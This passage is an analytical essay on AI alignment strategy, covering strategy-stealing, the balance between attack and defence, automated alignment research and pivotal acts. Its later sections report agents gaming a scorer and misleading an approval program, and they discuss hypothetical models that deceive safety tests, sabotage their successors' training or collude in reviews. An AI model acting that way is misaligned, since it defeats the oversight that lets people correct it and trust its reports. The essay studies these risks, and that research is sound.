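Christiano has a more general reason to expect that matching unaligned AI will protect people, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, which never does harm in these games, and then follow the same strategy as if playing second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

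Christiano applies the idea loosely to the world. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is useful for many different goals, as money, energy and computing power are, so people can gather it first and decide later what to do with it.

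Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people with equally capable aligned AI control the other 99 percent. The people could divide into 99 coalitions, each as rich as the unaligned AI, and each coalition could copy the unaligned AI's strategy. On average, they would end up with 99 percent of the influence. They could do better by joining forces to shut the unaligned AI down.

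Another commenter thought the word "assumption" was misleading, because Christiano is proposing that researchers work to make the claim true. Alignment is a large part of that work, since an unaligned AI that thinks better than any aligned one has a strategy nobody can copy. If the difference compounds, even a modest alignment tax eventually cancels a large head start, as in the earlier growth calculation.

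The example also depends on how resources are divided. Competitive alignment makes aligned AI as capable as unaligned AI, but it doesn't determine how much of each there is. If unaligned systems held half the world's resources, copying their strategies perfectly would leave people with half the influence. Anyone who relies on strategy-stealing therefore has to care about how widely and how early people adopt aligned AI.

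### Where copying fails

People may not be able to say what they want well enough for an AI to pursue it. Christiano hopes to avoid this problem by having people ask for something simple, roughly "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". A critic answered that people make mistakes an ideal strategist wouldn't, and that an aligned AI that defers to those mistakes will lose to an AI that plans for the long term without deferring to anyone. The critic suspected Christiano of using a narrow idea of people's preferences to argue that his systems were safe, and a broad one to argue that they were competitive.

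Christiano replied that the narrow systems in his writings were steps in training. The finished AI would learn from a still smarter one, and its judgement of which resources matter would take into account everything an unaligned AI knows. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes his goal harder to achieve, because the finished AI needs a good grasp of what people would want on reflection. An AI built for a single task can do without most of this understanding, which is an advantage of aiming at a pivotal act.

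Christiano also worries that some people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time, or won't care about the distant future. An unaligned AI that does care about it will save and invest more than they do. He thinks this gives such an AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic contest, although his critic pointed out that a one-time loss could still destroy much of the future's potential value. Neither a better training method nor a more powerful AI would solve these problems, so they are mainly a reason to work on rules and public understanding.

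Threats are harder to copy because an AI that cares nothing for human life can threaten a city, while people may have nothing comparable to threaten in return. People can refuse to give in, but they then have to survive the threats that the AI carries out. A coalition that owned 99 percent of everything might still give up a great deal to avoid losing a few million people, so people's share of resources is a poor measure of their safety. Threats don't by themselves make a pivotal act necessary, because competitive AI can help by finding the blackmailer and protecting the city.

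Aligned systems may also have to follow rules that their rivals ignore. In a passage quoted by Max Ra, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes says that out-of-control AGIs have an advantage because they can steal, lie, manipulate institutions, cause wars or blackouts, and act without getting many different people to agree. A company can't copy a strategy of breaking into other people's computers, even if its AI is perfectly obedient.

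The law also handicaps defenders, otto.barten and Martin argue in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), a post they wrote partly with AI. A private AI security firm may have few legal powers outside its clients' own servers. An AI police force could act only on its own territory, and only after somebody broke a law. An AI army could act abroad but might start a war. But defenders can expect lawful access to money, staff and official cooperation, which an AI in hiding has to steal or do without. Otto.barten and Martin conclude that the balance is uncertain and that humanity might face an existential threat even after solving alignment. If they are right, governments that want competitive AI to protect people will have to decide in advance what it may do.

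### When destruction is cheaper than protection

Bensinger's objection depends most on a different failure, which is that copying an attack doesn't undo it. If one group releases a plague, a second group gains nothing by releasing another. People need a defence instead, and it may take far more resources than the attack.

The ratio of the resources needed for defence to those needed for attack matters as much as the quality of anyone's AI. Suppose stopping an attack takes ten times the resources needed to mount it. A rival that devotes its entire 1 percent of the world's resources to attacks then forces everyone else to devote 10 percent to defence, which is painful but possible. If defence takes 200 times the resources, the other 99 percent isn't enough. If each side starts with half of the world's resources, any ratio above one is too high.

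Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gives the optimistic case in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*. He argues that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its more than fifty nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak thinks the same would hold for superintelligence, because it would strengthen attackers and defenders alike. If aligned systems greatly outnumbered unaligned ones, he argues, they would discover each dangerous technology first, leaving time to prepare. He therefore rejects Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that at some level of technology civilisation will be devastated by default.

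Barak thinks defence takes more than equal capability. In reply to a commenter who challenged him, he argued that aligned systems must completely dominate unaligned ones, with a ratio of power like that between the United States and North Korea rather than between the United States and Russia. His view is therefore compatible with Bensinger's claim that a world divided evenly between aligned and unaligned AI would be in terrible danger.

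The commenter expected superintelligence to compress about 100 years of technological progress into five and to produce many lethal technologies. Defenders would have to cope with all of them. If they had a 95 percent chance of surviving each of ten independent threats, they would survive all ten only about 60 percent of the time. The commenter accepted that defence is rarely impossible in principle, but pointed out that a civilisation can still be unable to achieve it. Humanity could not have deflected an asteroid in 1825, however much of its wealth it spent.

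Another commenter doubted that aligned systems would stay in the majority. AI systems can copy themselves, so they will differ much less than people do, and if alignment fails, it may fail in many of them for the same reason. One reply was that different companies will produce systems with different values. That would make it less likely that all the systems failed together, but companies using similar training methods could still make the same mistake.

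Ryan Greenblatt, who also took part in the discussion, thinks people could win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans, depending on which AIs the defenders can trust. He guesses that defence isn't at a great disadvantage at the highest levels of technology. But protection from disease might then require everyone to live inside a maximum-security laboratory or become software, which few people would call a successful defence. He notes that people could avoid all this by not letting a rogue superintelligence exist for long or do much. So for the most destructive technologies, even someone fairly optimistic about defence wants the prevention that a pivotal act is supposed to provide, though not necessarily from a single act or actor.

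### A defence system of unspecified form

The researcher who prefers the term "AI defense system" starts from this need and leaves the system's form open because nobody yet knows what is realistic. It might be one AI or thousands, and it might repair software, watch for dangerous projects or do something nobody has thought of. The researcher thinks the phrase "pivotal act" carries too many assumptions and tends to turn technical discussions into unproductive political arguments.

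Aiming at a defence system is a useful compromise because researchers must answer Bensinger's objection but don't have to plan a specific act such as melting GPUs. But it gives them less guidance than either of the other targets. With Christiano's benchmark, they know what to match, and with a named task, they know roughly how much capability they need. The capability that a defence system needs depends on the size of the attackers' advantage, which is disputed. If protection takes about as many resources as attack, competitive AI in the hands of most people might already be the defence system. If it takes a thousand times as many, the system has to stop attackers before they start, and must be far stronger or far more widespread than the attackers' AI.

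The researcher also doubts that people could build such a system by splitting the work into small pieces and checking each one, as amplification requires. Checking pieces separately works for a formal proof, where each step is valid or invalid on its own. But to judge a complicated informal argument, a person may have to learn a new way of thinking about the subject, which nobody can do from a small piece of it.

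It is harder to say how long any defence would last. In the discussion under otto.barten and Martin's post, Seth Herd argued that the usual measures would work against AGI but not against a superintelligence with superhuman ability to invent and plan. He called them a stopgap that would gain months or years. He considered existing nuclear weapons the biggest risk and recommended an essay by Byrnes that discusses how to defend against it. Even a stopgap could matter a great deal to Christiano, who expects a lot of thinking to happen in those years. It would matter less to Bensinger, unless somebody used the time to end the danger.

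### What cyber security can show

Computer networks are the best place to observe how AI changes the balance between attack and defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built simulated company networks and measures how far models get in attacking them without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these attacks, which has 32 steps and which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts in April 2026. The network had no active defenders, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected organisations.

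AISI then built a harder test with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The test had taken five months to design, build and secure. A model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

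These results show that attack is getting easier very quickly, but not that it is beating defence. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that made the test easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a network configuration error gave them a better starting position than intended. Above all, neither people nor AI responded during the attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But AISI believes the models can probably do more than they showed.

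Cyber security also suits strategy-stealing unusually well, because a defender can run the attacker's model on the defender's own network, find the same weakness and repair it. When AISI tried this on its own systems, every model it used found something worth fixing. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* suggests that AI can also help defenders detect and respond to attacks faster. The UK government has begun trying frontier models in its own cyber defence, though its article *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited idea of how models perform in real use.

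Defenders benefit only if they get a capability before attackers do. If a developer lets defenders use its strongest closed model before anyone else has an equally good one, they can look for weaknesses without facing equally capable attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives an idea of how long this head start lasts. Leading models that anyone can download performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone who has such a model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

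A head start of four to seven months helps an organisation that repairs its systems within hours, as Haigh recommends, but is nearly useless to one that takes a year. Meanwhile, attackers' tools are improving. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models far exceeded even that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

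Early access gives defenders better AI than attackers have, so if it works, that will be evidence that a lead helps. Bensinger's objection is about what happens once the lead is gone. Testing that would mean giving an attacker and a defender the same model and equal budgets, and seeing who wins.

### Why biology is a harder case

Defenders have fewer advantages in biology than in software. An engineer can send a fix to a billion computers in a day, but nobody can update a billion immune systems that fast or restore a person from a backup.

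The evidence about present AI is mildly reassuring. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a trial with 153 novices, which found no significant difference on its main measure between those who had AI help and those who didn't. However, the models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them. The trial also tested AI as an aid to novices, whereas Bensinger is concerned about an AI that doesn't need a human novice to do the work.

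Experts disagree about that danger even without advanced AI. In the discussion under *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Greenblatt argued that a small group of specialists trying to cause as much damage as possible could in principle create an organism that would kill most of humanity, if nobody stopped them. He allowed that intelligence agencies might stop such a group fairly easily if they tried. Another participant thought such an organism would be too difficult to create, and expected people to find countermeasures.

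Intelligence agencies would do so by finding the group before it finished rather than by curing the disease afterwards. Aligned AI could help them watch for such projects, which is ordinary work of the kind Christiano wants it to do. But this works only while dangerous projects need specialists, equipment or materials that somebody can notice. A far stronger AI might need fewer of these or hide them better, and neither a trial with novices nor a simulated company network can measure how well it would do either.

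## Can AI do the decisive research before it becomes dangerous?

Protecting people against an AI much stronger than today's would take a lot of new research, and Christiano and Yudkowsky both think people will need AI's help with it. Christiano thinks fairly ordinary systems, working alongside people, will speed up science and alignment research well before any of them could cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can do research on the necessary scale is already strong enough to kill everyone, so people would have to align it before it could help them.

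### Nanotechnology as a yardstick

Yudkowsky's usual example of such research is molecular nanotechnology, in which designers would plan the position of every atom in a machine. Living cells already use proteins as molecular machines. Proteins are long chains of small molecules that fold into useful shapes, which fairly weak forces hold in place. Yudkowsky thinks designers could do far better by joining the atoms throughout a machine with strong covalent bonds, like those in a diamond. He likens the difference between such machines and bacteria to the difference between aeroplanes and birds.

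In his scenario, an AI begins with proteins, because companies already make them to order. The proteins assemble into a crude factory, which builds stronger machines that can copy themselves using sunlight and air. The AI needs little more than an internet connection and one person who doesn't know what the work is for.

He chose this example because engineers have analysed in some detail what physics would allow. The example gives him a minimum for what a superintelligence could do, and he doesn't have to guess at technologies nobody has imagined.

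Much of the analysis of molecular nanotechnology goes back to Eric Drexler, whose books *Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems* introduced many people in this debate to the idea. Specialists have disputed it for decades. In a published exchange in 2003, the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley told Drexler that no mechanical arm could place atoms one at a time, because its fingers would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler answered that his designs needed no such fingers, and that enzymes are already working examples of molecular machinery.

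One critic on LessWrong doesn't dispute that the machines are possible, but thinks Yudkowsky leaves out the work needed to develop them. The critic argues that the published results on matter at this scale come from many laboratories with different equipment and technicians, so many accounts of how molecules behave would fit them. Even a superintelligence couldn't pick the right account, on this view, without new experiments and a lot of labour, probably by robots. Another reader finds self-copying machines plausible, since bacteria copy themselves, but thinks machines that seek out computer chips might be much harder to make. A third asks how anyone could know that the technology for a pivotal act can be designed without thinking about human minds, as Yudkowsky hopes.

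Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how a protein folds. AI has removed that objection, and Yudkowsky says he has heard it less often since AlphaFold 2. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to two of AlphaFold's developers and to David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer. But a new protein that binds to one target molecule is only a single part, which researchers still have to make and test. A factory that copies itself would need a great many parts that work together.

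Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require nanotechnology, as long as some other technology would give comparable power. It depends more on how much of the research an AI could do by thought alone. If the research took years of experiments, people could watch it and many weaker systems could share the work. But if the AI only had to send a few orders to a laboratory, the first system able to do the research might also be the first that nobody could stop.

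### Why useful research may require a dangerous AI

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay gives several reasons to doubt that it's possible to build an AI that designs molecular machines and can't do anything else.

Developers can't build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because whatever it learns about driving red cars works on blue ones too. Yudkowsky thinks methods for solving very hard problems generalize in the same way. He expects the best methods, which are also the ones training finds most easily, to work on problems that people would rather the AI left alone.

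The AI also can't practise the real task. A program can learn a board game by losing millions of times, but letting an AI fail to build nanotechnology a million times would be too expensive and dangerous. It also wouldn't get a thousand failed attempts at burning the world's GPUs, because people would notice. It would have to learn from cheap, safe tasks and then apply its abilities to the real one. Its good behaviour would have to carry over too, and developers could not find out beforehand whether it would.

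Yudkowsky argues that people can't make sure an AI's plan is safe just by reading it before letting the AI act. If they couldn't have made the plan themselves, he says, it relies on facts they don't know, so they can't foresee everything it will do. He compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to somebody in the thirteenth century, who could study it closely and still not understand why the air comes out cold. He thinks that if people can completely follow an AI's plans in some field, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

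A second AI could check the first one's work, but only if its goals favor an honest review. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI whose secret goal is to make paperclips reviews a nanotechnology design by an AI whose secret goal is to make staples. If the two can predict each other well enough, the reviewer might approve the design in return for a share of the universe. He expects this of systems that can reason about each other's code, so it is not an objection to using today's models as reviewers.

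These arguments apply best to one enormous task that nobody can rehearse. They apply much less to an AI that looks for mistakes in thousands of short reports, because its failures do little harm and a person can check a sample of its work.

### Large projects made from small tasks

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano predicts that AI systems will learn small tasks with quick feedback, and that large projects will combine these abilities. For example, one system might learn to plan a single experiment and another to find faults in a single instrument, each over millions of attempts, without either practising the whole project. He doesn't expect anybody to train an AI on small tasks and then ask it to invent nanotechnology in one go. He expects many people to work on the large projects at first, and fewer as automation spreads.

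Christiano expects AI to make small contributions to research, such as suggesting ideas, spotting problems and proposing repairs, well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he thinks it will be greatly speeding up alignment research too. He agrees with Yudkowsky that this doesn't guarantee a solution, since an AI may fail where people have failed. He also denies that alignment has to survive one drastic leap in intelligence, because developers can keep training a system while its intelligence gradually rises.

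Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking, too. He says that in almost every field of practical research and development, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. An engineer who could never have invented a better battery can still charge one and measure how long it lasts. But this shows only that the battery works. If an AI that may be hostile designed it, the engineer also needs to know that it does nothing else, and no short list of tests can establish that. Christiano's claim therefore holds much more clearly for an invention's usefulness than for its safety.

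Dividing up a project also creates more places for mistakes. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and AI gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time. It will complete all of them without an error only about 37 percent of the time. If people catch and correct nine out of ten errors, that rises to about 90 percent. Imperfect checking is therefore very valuable when errors are accidental, but an AI trying to sabotage the project would put its errors in steps it expected nobody to check.

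Drexler's own picture of advanced AI is closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018) describes AI as a growing range of services, each performing a task with limited time and resources. AI research is also a set of fairly narrow technical tasks, so developers can automate it piece by piece. He points out that AI systems were already designing some neural networks better than human experts could. Progress would then speed up further progress, but it would improve technology as a whole, without any single agent trying to make itself more powerful.

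Drexler's best example is a translation program. To translate any book perfectly, it would have to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives, and it might be superintelligent, but it would still only turn one text into another. Drexler also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. A system could keep its competence after its developers switched off its learning.

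Drexler expects some services, such as self-driving cars, to be agents. He thinks they would pursue limited goals and that people would still make the important choices. A military commander, for instance, would ask for several plans with different effects on the enemy, civilians and international opinion, then pick one. Another AI could predict which parts of a plan people would object to. He mainly fears that people will use such services badly or that the services will destabilise the world.

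An audience member asked Drexler whether a system that combined general learning with competence at everything would be more useful. He replied that "everything" isn't a task anyone can train a system to do. That may be true of training, but companies still have a reason to combine many services into one agent, because every decision left to a person takes time. The arrangement Drexler describes is safest when people keep combining the services themselves, and competition works against that.

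### When a test can score the research

Christiano's hopes depend heavily on alignment research, where he wants each generation of AI to help align the next. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of this work AI can already do. They used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

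Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read what others had tried, write up a new training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and send it to a separate program for scoring. It could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions. A method had to improve results on three to five tests at once to score well, because Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean of the fractions of the possible improvement it achieved on each test. A method that achieved 80 percent on two tests and nothing on a third scored zero. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

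For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. The benefits mostly carried over to simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents reduced the misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. In two runs on agreement with false beliefs, the full system achieved 23 and 29 percent of the possible improvement.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the problems from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each AI score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But being able to make so many attempts is a real advantage, and an agent cost only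 about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

Another experiment came closer to Christiano's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the early version's score on a behavioural audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the result probably overstates how well the method worked. The two models were only two points apart on Epoch's index, less than two months of progress at the recent rate. Christiano's plan proceeds by small steps, so the experiment is modest evidence for it, but it doesn't show whether the method works across a larger gap.

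A monitor found that agents had cheated on 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans, for example by inventing an innocent explanation for data that copied a test. None of these methods were included in the reported results. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an AI more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring itself.

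This arrangement works only if someone already has a good test. No such test exists for new or rare failures, and some may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, which makes each trial slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If they are right, AI won't speed up both equally, which is what Christiano hopes it will do.

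### When nobody has a test

The same model did badly on less structured work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. One paper was about how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded what it wrote.

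They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents could handle the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nearly all of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. They also began with hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they abandoned these hypotheses too early, after testing them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

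AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft over about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but didn't rethink the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, which would fit Christiano's view that checking is easier. They can't confirm this, because both papers were poor, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right each time.

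The evidence is thin, since it covers only two questions and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, though stronger models have appeared since. Arcadia Impact's alignment team reports a similar disappointment in *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026). The team built a system to speed up its own research and found it useful mainly for learning how such systems fail.

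Opus 4.8 could search through methods faster than experts when a program scored each method. But when it had to decide for itself what counted as progress, it mistook a weak experiment for a dead end. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference. Still, much of alignment theory resembles the second kind of work. In the diamond-in-the-vault problem, for instance, nobody has a test for whether the AI is reporting what it knows.

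### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics should be the best case for Christiano's claim about checking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced with an unreleased model, after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs also have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, even if nobody trusts the model or knows how it found the proof.

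Formalising and verifying a proof can also be quick. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model developed the solution in about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. People may have to help with this step, however. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that for a smaller set of results, the AI produced the mathematical arguments, but the company's staff helped to write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

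Without a formal version, the advantage can reverse. Only about 42 percent of the main results in the October release had one, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI admitted that the others might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in one proof, and corrected 14 more. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts often need months or years to review a major result. An AI that produces a plausible proof in three hours can therefore create far more checking than it saves. OpenAI had the same difficulty on a small scale in February, with ten research-level problems. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

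Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people must still judge whether the assumptions are sensible and whether the result matters. In alignment, researchers usually have no exact statement to prove. For example, nobody has expressed "this system will leave people in control" in a form that Lean could check. OpenAI's model does much of what Arbital's imagined theorem prover would do, though it isn't confined as that prover would be. Nobody knows which theorems would save the world, so the model has the same limitation as the imagined prover.

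### Whether trained skills stay narrow

A 2026 reassessment of Yudkowsky's essay argued that his point about red and blue cars had proved wrong in the way that matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars on training exercises for particular kinds of work, and a model that practises programming gets better at programming much faster than at other things. The reassessment concluded that companies could also train models specifically for safety work, such as catching another model when it cheats or reading records of its behaviour.

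A critic found programming an odd example, since it is one of the last skills people should want AI to have if they fear it will improve itself. The critic also thought specialised training can raise a skill only slightly above a model's general level. The writer asked why, if so, companies didn't train models on mathematics alone, which is cheaper, and wait for them to become good lawyers. The critic answered that such a model would eventually stop improving even at mathematics, because it would overfit to its exercises.

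Another participant mostly sided with the writer. When the first reasoning models appeared, this participant thought their new training might improve them at everything, as earlier training to follow instructions had. The gains carried over to other skills so little that the participant came to expect advanced AI somewhat later. But the participant agreed with the critic about alignment research. Programming improves quickly because companies want it, examples are plentiful, and a computer can often check whether a program works. None of this applies to the conceptual research the critic had in mind. AI companies have probably measured how much each kind of training improves other skills, but they rarely publish the results.

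If AI skills stay narrow, that would support Drexler's view, because developers could build specialists without making them good at everything. But it would weaken the case for expecting AI to pick up alignment theory as a by-product of learning to program. A weaker form of Yudkowsky's argument would still hold, because a model might stay narrow while it learns to write software and still need broad abilities, including dangerous ones, to carry out a project as large as a pivotal act.

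Another participant thought safety research was ahead, because the best published results of automated AI research concerned safety, not capability. They suggested that this was because many safety experiments need little computing power, so an AI can make more attempts. The critic replied that these weren't good examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with both views, since their agents made hundreds of attempts that each needed little computing power, and each attempt dealt with a failure that people already knew how to measure.

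The writer also doubted that people lose the ability to follow an AI's plans once it surpasses them. By April 2026, models were much better than the writer at finding security flaws in software, mostly because they were faster and more patient, but the writer could have understood everything they did if they had explained it. One reader answered that people might need months or years to understand a machine for destroying GPUs well enough to be sure it would attack nothing else. Experience with software security doesn't settle this, because an engineer who misunderstands a repair can usually undo it.

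The writer was also optimistic because AI improves in small steps, so developers only have to keep each model about as well behaved as the last. A commenter objected, much as Yudkowsky does, that steady progress can still cross a dangerous threshold. Suppose AI ability starts at minus 50, rises by one point a month, and does no harm below zero. For four years every new model passes its safety tests, and then an ordinary improvement produces one that passes by deception and secretly interferes with the training of its successors. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's checks for hidden aims depend partly on its models being unable to hide them, and thought these checks were becoming less reliable as the models improved.

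Christiano accepts that deception could keep people from noticing other problems, but he thinks researchers can study it in advance. In his view, everyone dies if they fail to solve it, whatever else they have learned, but solving it would let them find the remaining problems by experiment. Automated researchers have made a start. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested made small models less deceptive, but on tests where the examiners could tell a lie from the truth. Catching a model that knows more than its examiners is much harder.

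## Should one developer act for the world?

If automated research gave one company an aligned AI strong enough to stop every rival, the company would still have to decide whether to use it that way. Christiano thinks it shouldn't plan to, even if the AI does exactly what the company wants.

### Power over everyone's computers

To stop every other AGI project by force, a company would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all others. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the power required depends on the period, since a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may take much more than the ability to destroy, because a country with nuclear weapons can ruin a rival without being able to rule it. A ruler might also have to be safe from every present and future attack.

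In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano points out that Yudkowsky imagines a company gaining this much power and then using it for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. The same power would let the company dictate a new world order. Existing states would see the company as a threat to their survival, and Christiano thinks they would be right. A promise to restrict only computers wouldn't reassure them, because nobody could enforce it.

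Christiano prefers ordinary policy influence. He admits that persuading governments to restrict computers would be historically unusual, but he thinks the odds are much better than those Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. Preferring a takeover would require extreme confidence about how governments work, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough to have it. He also thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, and how strongly governments would respond.

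The more pessimistic someone is about alignment, the more reason they have to prefer a campaign for international restrictions to a pivotal act. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 10 percent chance of aligning its AI, a 50 percent chance of then getting past the world's governments, and a 50 percent chance of using its power only as promised. Its plan would have a 2.5 percent chance of working. A campaign with a 5 percent chance of success would be twice as likely to work, if the restrictions lasted until somebody solved alignment.

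A company might not get far enough ahead to act for the world. The usual argument is that inventions spread through trade and theft, and that weaker powers form coalitions against the strongest. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that gradual progress does not rule out domination. It reports that Christiano expects something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, a six-month lead would be equivalent to a lead of 5 to 50 years during the Industrial Revolution. A coalition's size might make up for being five years behind, but a fifty-year gap would be much harder to overcome, since a country that far behind in 1850 would have had no railways.

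### What the intention does to a company

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he rejects the conclusion that the first company with a safe AGI should shut the others down by force. By force he means hacking into their computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flooding the media with campaigns to close them by legal means, or threatening to do any of these.

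He argues that this plan does harm years before anyone carries it out. The company must hire people who will tolerate an adversarial attitude to the rest of the world, so other institutions stop wanting to work with it. As the company grows, its staff know each other less well and begin to suspect colleagues of disloyalty for holding opinions that are common outside the company. If the company gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and they may do something rash. Competitors hear about the plan from people who leave, which gives them reason to fear for their own safety and to take more risks to build powerful AI first.

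Critch thinks the argument for force assumes that the company must do everything itself. Before the company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who didn't believe in them and who can then help regulate the technology. He even thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear devices that ruin electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He objects only to AI companies planning to build them.

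John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered with the example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Its dangers had been demonstrated and people had plenty of ideas for regulating it, but the world had not banned it. Wentworth expected AI to be harder to regulate, because everybody knows what a plague looks like and no giant industry depends on making one. Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act while ignoring the effects of intending it beforehand. Wentworth accepted that the intention would cause trouble, but thought that aiming for an act by a single actor made carrying one out several orders of magnitude more likely, even after accounting for other people's reactions.

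Critch never compares the two routes' chances of success, as Wentworth complained, so his list of harms doesn't settle which one a desperate person should choose. Wentworth's estimate is no better supported, because the failure to ban one kind of biological research suggests that regulation is hard but isn't evidence of how easily a company could overpower every government.

Another commenter asked what the company would do after melting the GPUs. The commenter argued that every government would consider it an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories in a more hostile world. The company would therefore need an AI that could defeat all their armies, and would then have to become the government or win over the existing ones. The commenter doubted that such an AI would be much easier to build safely than one that fully shared human values. Wentworth suggested other acts, such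 as AI-driven propaganda, or nanomachines that destroy GPUs, do little else and are very hard to eradicate. The commenter expected people to find chips that the machines didn't recognise. If the company has to rule the world for years after the act, the limited machine that MIRI hoped for in 2017 would have to do far more than a small set of engineering jobs.

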